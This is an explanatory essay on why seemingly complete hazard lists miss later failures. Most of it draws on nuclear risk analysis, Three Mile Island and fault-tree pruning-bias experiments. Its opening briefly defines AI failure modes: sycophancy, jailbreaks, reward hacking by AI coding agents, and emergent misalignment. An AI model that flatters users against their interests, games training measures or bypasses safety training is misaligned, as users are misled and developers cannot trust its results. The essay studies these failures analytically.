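# Why comprehensive-looking lists of AI hazards missed failures that appeared later

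## What it means for a list of hazards to be complete

A hazard taxonomy is a list of hazards, or ways a system can go wrong, sorted into categories. Researchers have published such taxonomies for artificial intelligence since 2015, and some describe theirs as systematic, comprehensive or exhaustive. Four kinds of failure in AI models became prominent later. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training should prevent. Reward hacking is scoring well on the measure developers use in training or testing without doing the intended task, and it is now a familiar problem in AI agents that write code. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that results from fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad example. Fine-tuning is further training of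 an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

Whether the older lists missed these failures depends on what counts as covering them. Engineers who assess the risks of reactors and rockets were debating that question long before AI researchers faced it.

### Hazards, failure modes and unknown unknowns

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as the gas supply to a kitchen stove. A failure mode is a specific way a system goes wrong. For example, the stove's flame blows out, the valve stays open and the room fills with gas. A landlord's safety checklist with headings for gas, electricity, water and fire is a small hazard taxonomy.

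A landlord may list the boiler as a hazard without knowing how often boilers of that make leak carbon monoxide. Because the boiler is on the list, someone can see that the leak rate is missing and measure it. If the landlord has never heard of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into basements, nothing on the list shows that it is missing. Radon is then an unknown unknown, a hazard that the people making the list have not thought of. The phrase was already common in American defence procurement by the late 1960s, decades before Donald Rumsfeld made it famous at a press briefing in 2002.

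*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) distinguishes risk from hazard with the example of an ocean. The ocean is the hazard, and the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat but small on the *Queen Elizabeth*, because the liner acts as a safeguard. More safeguards reduce the risk, but never to zero. Knowledge is also a safeguard, because a driver who knows about a hole in the road around the corner is safer than one who doesn't.

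Kaplan and Garrick's other example is a real case from Los Angeles, where some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If asked, the man would have said that reaching in for his letters wasn't risky, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. Kaplan and Garrick conclude that risk is relative to the observer. The same is true of a list of hazards, which records what its authors knew when they wrote it. Nothing in the list marks an unknown unknown, so its authors can't find one by rereading it.

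### Risk as a set of triplets

Kaplan and Garrick start from three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each scenario then gives one row of a table, a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ describes the scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ measures the damage. The risk is the whole set:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan's later talk, *The Words of Risk Analysis* (1997), gives a sample row for a fire or explosion, with a likelihood of 0.01% and consequences of $100,000 in damage, two injuries, environmental problems and some embarrassment. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) still uses the definition's three questions and adds a fourth, about the period over which the events might happen.

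Kaplan and Garrick keep the whole table and reject the common formula "risk is probability times consequence", because it treats a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance as the same when their products are equal. They also note that without the probabilities, the remaining pairs (sᵢ, xᵢ) describe the hazard. A hazard taxonomy is roughly the risk table without its likelihood column, and often with little in its damage column.

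Each row is also a category. "Pipe break" covers breaks of many sizes in many places, each causing slightly different damage. A list can therefore include every broad category while omitting nearly all the specific cases, so an author who calls a list complete should specify the level of detail.

The definition also requires the table to be complete, since a table with missing rows describes a smaller risk. Kaplan later added a small "c", for "complete", to the closing bracket, and explained that analysts want all the possible scenarios, "or at least all the important ones", which is a much lower standard.

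Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2018), in *Scenario Analysis for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Waste Repositories*, distinguish completeness, which means covering everything, from comprehensiveness, which means covering enough to reach a conclusive verdict on safety. In their review of 14 repository assessments and the surrounding literature, they found no agreed interpretation of comprehensiveness. Assessors typically promised to examine all the "relevant" scenarios without settling whether relevance depended on probability, consequences or something else. Tosoni, Salo and Zio propose covering every scenario in which a repository fails to meet some performance target, such as one in which the copper wall of a waste canister corrodes right through. A reviewer can check whether an assessment has done this, but a claim to be comprehensive is much harder to disprove when it comes with no criterion.

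### Different methods give different lists

Analysts still have to find the scenarios that fill the rows, which Kaplan called "part science and a large part art". They can start with an initiating event, such as a burst pipe, and trace the possible outcomes, which produces an event tree. They can also start with a bad end state and work back through its possible causes, which produces a fault tree, or start in the middle and work in both directions. Kaplan also admired a Russian technique called Anticipatory Failure Determination, in which the analyst asks how to make something go wrong on purpose instead of asking what could go wrong.

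Kaplan and Garrick, working with the systems engineer Yacov Haimes, later acknowledged that these methods can produce different sets of scenarios for the same problem. They thought this was no trouble in practice but awkward in theory, because the set of scenarios is part of their definition of risk. By that definition, two teams using different methods could find different risks for the same plant. Kaplan, Garrick and Haimes refined the definition to address this.

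In practice, it is hard to tell what a list of hazards has left out. Two lists may sort the same hazards into different categories, or one may include a hazard that the other lacks. Nobody can tell which from a single list, however orderly it looks, so an author who used only one method has a weak basis for calling the result complete.

### The residual category

Kaplan and Garrick were answering critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the US government's 1975 assessment of accident risks at American nuclear power plants. They fairly paraphrase the objection as the claim that every analysis is incomplete, because any analysis is finite and the true list of scenarios is infinite. The critic worries only about the scenarios that nobody thought of, and no amount of care in the analysis will remove that worry.

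Part of their reply is that any alternative a country builds to reactors also needs a risk analysis, which will have the same inherent limitation, so the limitation can't favour one option over another. This would hold if every option had about the same amount of unlisted risk, but there is good reason to doubt that. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, argue that known causes can be just a small fraction of all the causes of accidents, especially in new systems. Incompleteness is then a stronger objection to an unfamiliar technology than to one with a long record.

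Since the rows are categories anyway, Kaplan and Garrick add one more, s with the index N+1, and call it "other". This residual category holds, by definition, every scenario that is not elsewhere on the list, so adding it makes the list logically complete. They admit that this looks like a trick, but argue that it turns the question of what to do about scenarios you haven't thought of into an ordinary question about what probability to assign to one row. They add that there is always some evidence about that row, namely that none of its scenarios has happened yet, since "otherwise we would have included them elsewhere on the list".

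Kaplan and Garrick turn that evidence into a number using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in light of evidence. The revised belief in each possible value is proportional to the earlier belief in it multiplied by the probability of the evidence if that value were true. They give no numerical example for the residual row, but one is easy to work out with a standard choice of curve.

Let λ be the true number of off-list events per year. Before looking at the record, the analyst describes a belief about λ with a gamma distribution, a curve over the positive numbers with a shape a and a rate b. Its height at λ is proportional to λ^(a−1) · e^(−bλ), and its mean is a/b. If events arrive independently at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). Multiplying the two gives

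λ^(a−1) · e^(−(b+T)λ)

which is another gamma curve with the same shape and with rate b + T. The expected frequency after T quiet years is therefore a/(b+T). Adams (2017), in *Risk, Failure Probability, and Failure Rate*, a short NASA guide, gives the general rule: add the number of events to the shape and the time to the rate. After k events the estimate is (a+k)/(b+T).

Setting a = 1 and b = 10 amounts to starting as if one off-list event had occurred in ten years. The expected frequency is initially 1/10, or 0.1 a year, and falls to 1/50, or 0.02 a year, after 40 years without an off-list event. The chance of at least one in the following decade is then still about 17%.

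The result depends on the starting curve. Adams also gives a version for analysts with little prior information, a = 0.5 and b = 0, which yields 0.0125 from the same 40 years. When few years are on record, the answer is mostly the analyst's guess, and people tend to guess low for possibilities that nobody has spelled out, such as those in an "other" category. The National Academies describe an experiment in which participants estimated how likely a death in the United States was to come from an unnatural cause. Separate estimates for accidents, homicides and other unnatural causes added up to about 70% more than a single estimate for all unnatural causes.

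### Why the residual category always shows zero

The bigger problem is that adding a surprise to the list removes it from the residual row's count. Suppose the plant has four surprises over those 40 years, one a decade, and after each one the analysts sensibly give the event its own row. In year 40 the residual row contains no events, so the formula gives 0.02 a year. Counting the four events as surprises gives (1+4)/(10+40), or 0.1 a year, the same as the initial estimate. That figure is better because events that weren't yet on the list happened once a decade throughout.

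Kaplan and Garrick write that the count is zero at every plant because they would have added any such scenario to the list if it had occurred. They treat the zero as evidence like any other. But the count would be zero whether surprises were rare or common, so it can't distinguish between the two. In Bayes' theorem, the probability of the evidence is 1 for every value of λ, and the revised belief is the same as the old one. The factor e^(−λT) applies only if the analysts write the list in year 0, leave it unchanged, and record everything that later falls outside it. Forty years with nothing recorded would then be evidence that surprises are rare.

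The falling estimate still has some justification, because each surprise that engineers understand and repair should leave fewer unlisted scenarios. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, found this pattern in spaceflight. Across several launch vehicles, the probability of loss fell by half over about 40 flights, which they attributed to a policy of removing each unknown or underappreciated risk as soon as its cause became known.

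The pool of undiscovered hazards can also grow again. NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the Space Shuttle's external tank, in order to comply with a workplace safety directive. More debris then struck the orbiter, and the total risk of losing a crew rose by about 80%, according to the retrospective estimate that Benjamin and colleagues use. We also can't infer the size of the pool from a record without accidents. The Shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew before *Challenger* broke up on the 25th flight. Using a later risk model, Benjamin and colleagues put the actual risk just before that flight at about five times what a detailed analysis would have predicted at the time. Before the 87th flight, the ratio was still about three. Any errors in the later model carry over to these estimates, but if they are roughly right, an analysis that counted undiscovered hazards as zero would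 have missed most of the risk.

Regulators have mostly given up trying to list hazards that nobody has thought of. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls the uncertainty in a risk estimate due to omissions from the analysis "completeness uncertainty", and divides it into a known and an unknown part. The known part includes deliberate omissions, such as earthquakes at a plant that has no earthquake model yet. For these, the NRC accepts a bounding analysis, a deliberately pessimistic calculation showing that the omission can't matter much. Analysts can't do this for a scenario they haven't imagined, so the NRC addresses the unknown part by other means, such as safety margins.

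Everett and Dezfuli go around the empty row. They start from a belief about how often systems of a given type fail from any cause at all, based on familiarity with similar systems, and take away what the known causes explain. If the total probability of failure is P_T and the known causes account for P_K, and the known and unknown causes are independent, the unknown causes account for

P_U = (P_T − P_K) / (1 − P_K)

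If the total risk is 0.3 and known causes contribute 0.1, unknown causes contribute about 0.22, more than twice as much. This calculation requires similar systems with a track record, which launch vehicles have. Their failure rate has historically not fallen below about 1 in 200 launches, so a claim of 1 in 5,000 for a new rocket would invite skepticism regardless of its fault trees. For a system with few precedents, the method has much less data to draw on. Other estimates rely on how often new kinds of events occur, which also requires a record of past surprises.

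### Three ways a list can match a later failure

A residual category, such as "other hazards," makes a list logically complete without helping anyone anticipate a particular hazard. So do categories defined so that every possible case falls into one of them, such as "harms that somebody intended" and "harms that nobody intended." Every future failure fits one of these two categories, but an engineer could not use them to prevent an accident. Judging an old list only by whether it had room for a new failure therefore favors the vaguest lists.

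A fairer comparison takes three separate tests:

- **Category match:** the earlier taxonomy had a category into which the later failure fits.
- **Mechanism match:** the earlier taxonomy described how the later failure would come about.
- **Priority match:** somebody ranked the failure as important, or tested for it, before it became prominent.

The landlord's checklist gets a category match for radon if it has a heading for air quality. It gets a mechanism match if it describes gas entering through cracks in the basement floor, and a priority match if it puts a radon test near the top of the list or if somebody has already run one. A list can do well on one test and badly on another. Benjamin and colleagues describe the scenarios behind the losses of *Challenger* and *Columbia* as underappreciated, which is different from saying that nobody had thought of them. A longer list would not have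 solved the problem in *Columbia*'s case because, according to the National Academies, an existing risk analysis contained recommendations that could have reduced the risk.

Readers must judge how broad a category can be before matching a failure to it becomes meaningless, and two careful readers may disagree about a particular case. Publication dates are less open to dispute. A taxonomy counts only if it was published before anyone first documented the failure, since a later one could simply have copied it in. If a list has been revised, the version that counts is the one available when the failure was first documented.

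## The Reactor Safety Study and the accident at Three Mile Island

The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was an unusually large and careful attempt to list the ways a machine could fail, but less than four years after its publication a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island. The Atomic Energy Commission began the study in 1972, and its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published it. Engineers usually call it by its report number, WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led 60 people and various consultants for three years, at a cost of about four million dollars. About 50 commercial reactors of the relevant type were running in the United States and none had ever melted down, so Rasmussen's team had to calculate the risk instead of estimating it from past accidents.

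### Event trees and fault trees

*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, by the NRC's historian (Wellock, 2021), describes the team's main innovation as joining two kinds of diagram, and illustrates them with a parachute jump. One of these, the event tree, starts with the jump and follows what happens next. If the main chute opens, the jumper lands safely. If it doesn't, the reserve chute either opens or fails, so the tree ends in three outcomes, one of them fatal.

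A fault tree traces one of those failures back to its causes. The reserve chute fails if it tangles or never deploys. It never deploys only if the rip cord breaks and the automatic release fails. The release fails if its altimeter malfunctions or its battery is dead. If either of two causes is enough, analysts join them with an "or" gate and add their probabilities, which is accurate enough when both are small. If the failure needs both causes, they use an "and" gate and multiply the probabilities, provided the causes are independent.

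The team first worked out where a reactor's radioactive material was. Most of it was in the core, and much of the rest was in the pool that holds spent fuel. Large amounts could escape only if fuel melted, and fuel in the core could melt only if it produced heat faster than the cooling removed it. That left two kinds of accident. In a loss-of-coolant accident, water escapes through a break. The other kind begins with a transient, a disturbance such as a power cut that forces the reactor to shut down. Immediately after shutdown, radioactive decay still produces heat at about 7% of the earlier rate, so the core still needs cooling.

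At this level the list is nearly exhaustive because it follows from the physics of heat, but at lower levels it depends on what engineers know about pipes, pumps and people. The team divided coolant losses into three sizes of pipe break and three kinds of rupture elsewhere, then drew event trees for what might follow.

In the NRC study's simplified example, a large pipe breaks and four systems matter: electric power, emergency cooling, removal of radioactivity, and the containment building around the reactor. Each system either works or fails, which gives 2⁴, or 16, possible paths. None of the other systems can run without power, and dropping the impossible combinations removes about half the paths.

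Fault trees then give the probability that each system fails. The safety systems lose power if they lose either alternating current, which drives the equipment, or direct current, which operates the controls. If each has a 0.001 chance of failing, the chance of losing power is about 0.002. Alternating current fails only if the outside grid and the plant's diesel generators both fail. The team continued down each branch until it reached parts, such as valves and pumps, with known failure rates.

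Multiplying two parts' failure probabilities gives far too low a chance of both failing when one cause can disable both. For example, two pumps may fail together if the same mechanic serviced them wrongly. Engineers call this a common-cause or common-mode failure, and Rasmussen's team considered it the most uncertain area of the study.

### One accident sequence through the method

When a plant loses power from the outside grid, the system that normally carries away the reactor's heat stops, so the plant needs its auxiliary feedwater, a backup supply of water to the steam generators. Experience suggested that such a loss would happen about once every five years at each reactor.

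The fault tree for that backup gave a failure probability of 0.00015 when outside power was lost, nearly four times the figure with outside power available. The backup's electric pumps then needed the emergency diesel generators, and at the plant the team studied, two reactors shared one generator that could supply only one of them in an outage. The team found this dependency by tracing the connections.

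Operators could still prevent a meltdown if the grid came back within about an hour. The chance that it wouldn't was 0.2. The frequency of the whole sequence was therefore

0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006 per year,

or about once in 170,000 years for one reactor. The team went on to ask what would happen to the containment. About half the time, power would return soon enough to run the systems that protect it. If it didn't, the containment had roughly a 60% chance of bursting under pressure, so this route led to a large release about twice in a million years.

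All the sequences together gave an estimate of about one core melt per reactor every 20,000 years. Wellock writes that this surprised regulators, who were used to thinking of a meltdown as a one-in-a-million event. Also unexpectedly, the largest contribution in the pressurized-water reactor, one of the two designs in the study, came from breaks between half an inch and two inches wide. These led to a core melt about 20 times in a million years, compared with 3 times for the large breaks that had dominated safety planning. Small breaks were ten times as frequent, and the emergency cooling for them was not much more reliable.

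### What the team claimed about completeness

The NRC's Reactor Safety Study concedes in its summary that there is "no way of proving" that the analysis covered every accident sequence that contributes to public risk. But it argues that, because the approach was systematic, Rasmussen's team is unlikely to have overlooked an accident that would significantly change the total risk.

The argument that the Reactor Safety Study's fault trees were complete was strongest at the top of the trees, where physics limited the ways fuel could melt, and weaker further down. The main report acknowledges that two analysts would probably draw different fault trees for the same system, and that an analyst must eventually stop and assume the remaining causes don't matter. Readers can't easily check that decision. Experiments on fault trees have found that people tend not to notice a missing branch.

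Some gaps were deliberate. The team left sabotage out of the calculation because it had no convincing way to estimate how often anyone would try it. It also examined only two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and applied the results to 100 reactors.

### The Lewis review

The confident tone of the summary drew complaints. According to the agency history *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), Representative Morris Udall told the NRC in 1977 that many people thought the study gave a misleading impression of its "certainty and comprehensiveness". The NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis, including both critics and defenders of the study. They published their findings in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978).

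They agreed that no set of trees can be complete in the mathematical sense. They thought the useful question was whether analysts could show, with reasonable assurance, that they had left out only small contributions. They defined a significant omission as one that would change the overall risk by a factor of two or more. Few hazard lists include a standard that someone could later use to show that the list fell short.

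By that standard the reviewers knew of no significant omission, but they disagreed about how reassuring this was. Some had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". Others reasoned that if the study had missed important accidents, early signs of them should have appeared during several hundred reactor-years of operation. Nobody had recognized any, except possibly a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. These reviewers concluded that any missing accident sequences would multiply the risk by a small factor at most. Frank von Hippel, another reviewer, doubted that anyone could be so confident about a system as complex as a reactor.

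Von Hippel's caution was reasonable because the lack of meltdowns so far was weak evidence. Even at ten times the estimated rate, there was about an 86% chance of no meltdown in 300 reactor-years. The argument therefore depended on someone noticing the early signs, and nobody had yet searched for them systematically.

Lewis and colleagues were harsher about the numbers. They couldn't tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were sure that the study's error bounds, a factor of five in either direction, were "greatly understated". Their reasons included thin data, poor statistics and the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures. They were also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error contributed as little as the study claimed.

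The reviewers nevertheless judged the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. Von Hippel again had doubts, this time about whether it could be used to show with confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience alone could establish. The reviewers also complained that the agency had neglected the study's most useful result, its ranking of accidents. Transients, small coolant losses and human errors were important contributors to risk, but the NRC gave them too little priority in both research and regulation. When the agency did act on a finding, the benefit could be large. The study had found that a weakness in certain check valves could let high-pressure water burst a low-pressure system outside the containment, and by 1978 the weakness had been addressed at the affected reactors.

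In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. It warned against using the absolute risk figures uncritically and called the peer review inadequate, though it still valued the study's insights. The agency kept the method and much of the analysis, although newspapers reported that it had repudiated the whole study.

### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on March 28, 1979, pumps in the secondary cooling loop failed at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, but an unauthorized maintenance procedure kept the backup pumps from working. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as designed. The valve then failed to close, although the control panel indicated that it had. Cooling water escaped through it, causing a small loss-of-coolant accident that the operators didn't recognize. Misled by their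 instruments, they turned off pumps that the reactor needed, and part of the core melted. The containment held, and people outside the plant received no significant dose of radiation.

Wellock presents the accident as a vindication of the study. He writes that Rasmussen's team had prophetically identified key weaknesses that led to it, and he lists small breaks and human error among the study's main findings. Robert Budnitz, one of the Lewis reviewers, went further in a 2015 lecture that Bartel quotes, saying that even 40 years later there were no important accident sequences the study had missed. But Bartel also notes that the analysis of Surry contains no sequence in which operators turn off the pumps they need because someone has misread a meter.

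These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they describe the accident at different levels of detail. The Reactor Safety Study listed the general category, a small loss of coolant leading to core damage. That match is less impressive because any meltdown in the core had to begin with a loss of coolant or a transient.

The Reactor Safety Study only partly anticipated how the accident at Three Mile Island happened. It did include human error, such as operators omitting a required step. For example, it estimated how often they would fail to realign the cooling system when the first supply of water ran out after a pipe break. At Three Mile Island, however, the operators misunderstood what was happening and intervened in a system that could have helped them. A tree that covers only whether pumps work can miss the possibility that someone will switch off a working pump. The Lewis reviewers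 had noticed a related gap, that the study gave operators too little credit for adapting. They described this as a major source of excess caution, thinking of the Browns Ferry fire, where operators had improvised successfully. Six months later, the operators at Three Mile Island improvised and made the accident worse.

Three Mile Island had a different manufacturer and different steam generators from Surry, so the study's analysis of Surry could not be expected to match the exact sequence of the accident. But those differences also weaken the case for extending the study's results to 100 reactors. Bartel credits the study with predicting that the containment would limit the damage, but this needs qualifying. Rasmussen's team did expect most meltdowns to harm few people, but it assumed that the molten core would eventually melt through the containment floor into the ground. At Three Mile Island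 the fuel never left the reactor vessel.

The study was strongest in ranking hazards. It ranked small breaks as the leading cause of core melt in this type of reactor more than three years before the accident, and the Lewis reviewers repeated the warning six months before it. The weakness here was in how regulators used the ranking. We can't know whether better training for small breaks would have prevented the accident.

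The Reactor Safety Study estimated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the chance of at least one in the roughly 300 reactor-years that large commercial plants had accumulated by 1978 was about 1.5%. At the top of the study's stated range, a rate five times as high, it was about 7%. One accident can't settle the true rate, especially when we do the calculation because it happened, but the accident fits the reviewers' view that the study's error bounds were too narrow.

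### Searching the record for near-accidents

Lewis and colleagues had asked for analysis of accident precursors, events that could have led to a serious accident if more had gone wrong. After Three Mile Island, Minarick and Kukielka searched for precursors in a study for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (1982). They screened about 19,400 reports that plants had filed between 1969 and 1979 and reviewed 529 in detail. They identified 169 precursors and classed 52 as significant.

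This check starts from events that happened, so it can pick up a strange combination of failures that no analyst has drawn on a tree. In 1977, for example, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island. Operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency water supply. The reactor was at low power and suffered no serious damage. The mechanism missing from the trees was already on record 18 months before the accident at Three Mile Island.

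The search finds only events that plant staff notice and report, and it can't find a hazard whose first appearance is a disaster. Analysts also need some model of the plant to judge how close an event came to damaging the core, so the findings are independent of the original list, but their ranking is less so.

### Completeness uncertainty in the regulator's guidance

The NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs*, published in 2009, lists incompleteness as one of three kinds of uncertainty in a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the type of analysis that Rasmussen's team pioneered. Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about numerical inputs, such as how often a valve sticks. Model uncertainty is about how analysts represent a process, such as the spread of a fire. Completeness uncertainty is about what the analysis leaves out, whether or not the analysts know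 they have omitted it.

Sabotage was a known omission from the 1975 study. The team named it and gave a reason for leaving it out, so a critic could ask for more work on it. When a bounding analysis isn't enough to deal with a known omission, the NRC guidance offers ways to compensate, such as restricting the change a plant wants to make or adding protective measures.

None of the trees for Surry had a placeholder for operators turning off the pumps, so there was nothing for a critic to question or an analyst to bound. The guidance also calls for monitoring, feedback and corrective action, which can catch a problem after the analysis is finished. Like the search for precursors, these measures work only if the problem gives some warning before it does serious harm.

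Even specialists looking for gaps in a risk assessment mostly find gaps of a kind they already know. In 2012 the NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, brought experts together to list the uncertainties in several newer areas of reactor risk assessment, including fires and earthquakes. The draft report, *Joint Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Electric Power Research Institute Workshop* (2012), describes 78 issues in detail and classes six of them as completeness uncertainty. All six are omissions that someone at the workshop could already name, such as how to account for operators who restore a failed system during a fire.

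## Experiments on causes left out of a fault tree

Nobody could measure how well the reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study spotted missing branches, because nobody had a complete fault tree to check against. In *Fault Trees*, the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) drew a fault tree for a car that fails to start. To get around the problem, they removed branches themselves, giving some people the full tree and others a version without three of its major branches. They then checked whether the second group allowed for what was missing.

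### The full tree and the pruned trees

The full tree's seven branches were the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, mischief such as vandalism, and "all other problems". The last is a residual category, like the extra row Kaplan and Garrick added to their table of risks.

Ninety-three college students saw the full tree. Another 29 saw a pruned tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. Each pruned tree kept three named branches plus "all other problems".

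Every group read a warning that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities" (instructions reprinted in Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980, *Facts vs. Fears*). The students then imagined 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, and estimated how many of the delays each branch had caused.

Leaving a cause out of a fault tree doesn't change how often it stops a car from starting. Students who saw the full tree attributed 19.5% of failures to the starting system, 14.4% to the ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to "all other problems". When the first three branches were removed, "all other problems" should have received the combined 46.8%, but students who saw that shorter tree gave the category 14.0%.

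| Who judged | Branches removed | "All other" on the full tree | "All other" on the pruned tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The first group of students answered almost as if the missing causes didn't exist. Deleting the three branches from the full-tree answers and scaling up the rest to 100% would raise the battery's share from 26.4% to 43.2% and the share for "all other problems" from 7.8% to 12.8%. The students' averages were 43.2% and 14.0%. The second group did slightly better. If they had ignored the missing causes entirely, they would have given "all other problems" 16.7%, but they gave it 22.7%.

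These groups were small, but the gaps were large and a second study found them again. In that study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought starting failures were less common overall. This is more worrying for risk analysis than misjudging each cause's share of the failures, because the shorter list of causes made the whole problem seem smaller.

The figures in the last column come from other people's estimates, not repair records. The experiment therefore shows that the groups' estimates were inconsistent, but not which group was closer to the truth. The full tree must also leave out some causes, and the students who saw it may have underestimated those too. If so, the correct figures for the pruned trees would be even higher.

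### Car mechanics

Fischhoff and his colleagues repeated the test with professional mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw the one without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. The mechanics' estimates differed from the students'. For example, they blamed the battery for 41.0% of failures, compared with the students' 26.4%. But the mechanics who saw the shorter tree also gave "all other problems" less than half of what it should have received.

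Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people, but the mechanics did slightly better than that suggests. When branches were removed, the mechanics moved about 41% of those branches' share to "all other problems", while students who saw the same tree moved 16%. The study had so few mechanics that the size of this advantage is very uncertain.

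In a later replication, the first experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, Ofir (2000) also found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still didn't adjust fully for the missing branches. By then researchers called the effect "pruning bias".

### Splitting branches and adding detail

In the 1978 experiments, the psychologists also changed how the tree presented the causes it listed. In one version, they divided the ignition system into two branches, one for ignition and one for distribution. People attributed about 30% more failures to a given set of problems when it appeared as two branches rather than one. The experiment on unnatural deaths that the National Academies describe had a similar result.

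The amount of detail mattered much less. Adding specific faults under all or some of the branches had only small effects. People who saw only a branch's name could judge fairly accurately how troublesome it would look with all its details filled in.

The choice of headings on a hazard list can matter more than the length of the entries. If a landlord's checklist has separate headings for kitchen, electrical and heating fires but only one for flooding, fire will probably look like a bigger share of the danger, even without new evidence about fires. If flooding has no heading at all, long and careful notes about fires won't remind anyone of it.

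*Medicine in words and numbers* (2007) reports a related effect in medical diagnosis. Participants read three cases and estimated the probability of each possible diagnosis. Some saw two named diagnoses and "other", while the rest saw a longer list that spelled out what "other" contained. The estimates should have added up to 100%, but they exceeded it with both lists, and by more with the longer one. The students who judged the car had to make their answers add up to 100, so whatever they added to one branch they had to take from another. The medical participants were not held to that total in practice, and naming more possibilities raised it.

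### Three explanations for the missing share

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people give "all other problems" too little.

One explanation is availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The words "ignition system" may remind a driver of worn spark plugs, but "all other problems" brings nothing specific to mind.

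Another explanation is that some causes could belong to more than one branch. With the full tree, a student might count a bad connection between the battery and the starter motor under the starting system. If that branch is removed, the student might count it under the battery instead. "All other problems" would then get less than its full share, even though the student had not forgotten the cause.

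The third explanation is credibility. People may assume that whoever drew the tree included the important causes, so a low estimate for everything else would be sensible. This explanation is the most charitable to the participants, because it would mean that the psychologists misled them with a tree that left out causes any competent engineer would include.

Russo and Kolzow tried to separate the effects of credibility, availability and ambiguity. They tested credibility by varying how credible a cover story made the tree seem. They isolated availability by observing people thinking of causes for the fault, and measured ambiguity by separately observing people sorting causes into categories. They concluded that availability was a broad threat to estimates of this kind. Ambiguity made the estimates worse whenever a tree's designers couldn't remove it from the causes or the categories. Participants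 had clear ideas about what a credible fault tree looks like, but credibility explained none of the underestimation.

The students in 1978 had read a warning that the list might be incomplete, but it wasn't enough. Such a warning could have fixed much of the problem if credibility had been the cause. Still, a cover story in an experiment is a weak substitute for the reputation of a government agency or a famous laboratory, so trust in the author may matter more when people read a real report.

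### A pull toward equal shares

In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Fox and Clemen later proposed a different mechanism. They suggest that people start by giving every listed category the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. The probabilities people give therefore depend on how many categories the list has, which Fox and Clemen call partition dependence.

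The splitting result fits the idea that people start by giving every branch an equal share and then adjust. With seven branches, each starts at 1/7, or about 14%. Splitting one branch makes eight, so its two halves together start at 2/8, or 25%. People's adjustments remove only part of that increase.

Pruning should have a similar effect. On the full tree, "all other problems" and the three branches that are later removed together start with 4/7 of the total, or 57%. On the pruned tree, "all other problems" has to cover the same causes but starts with 1/4, or 25%.

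Fox and Clemen argue that availability, ambiguity and participants' guesses about what the experimenter wants can't fully explain partition dependence. The pull toward equal shares can't fully explain the car experiment either, because someone who starts at 25% and moves part of the way toward 46.8% should end up between the two. The students gave the residual category 14.0%, and the other two groups with pruned trees also gave it less than 25%. The most likely reason they went below an equal share is that few of the missing causes came to mind. Availability and the pull toward equal shares probably both affected the estimates.

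In Fox and Clemen's five studies, the bias was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis were still prone to it. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated parts of an earlier set of experiments on the basic phenomenon, using 603 Americans and a method they had committed to in advance. The results were mixed but mostly supportive. The experiments made small changes to the wording of questions. For example, asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, yes and no, while asking whether the hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven. The wording shifted people's estimates in most scenarios, though by less than in the original experiments. It had no consistent effect on one estimate or on a choice between bets. None of these tasks used a fault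 tree, so they support the general mechanism more than its role in the car experiment.

### Listing causes before judging them

Ofir found that asking people to think of missing causes before they estimate anything can backfire. People who had to produce more causes gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who had to produce fewer. They found the longer task harder, and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that few other causes were left.

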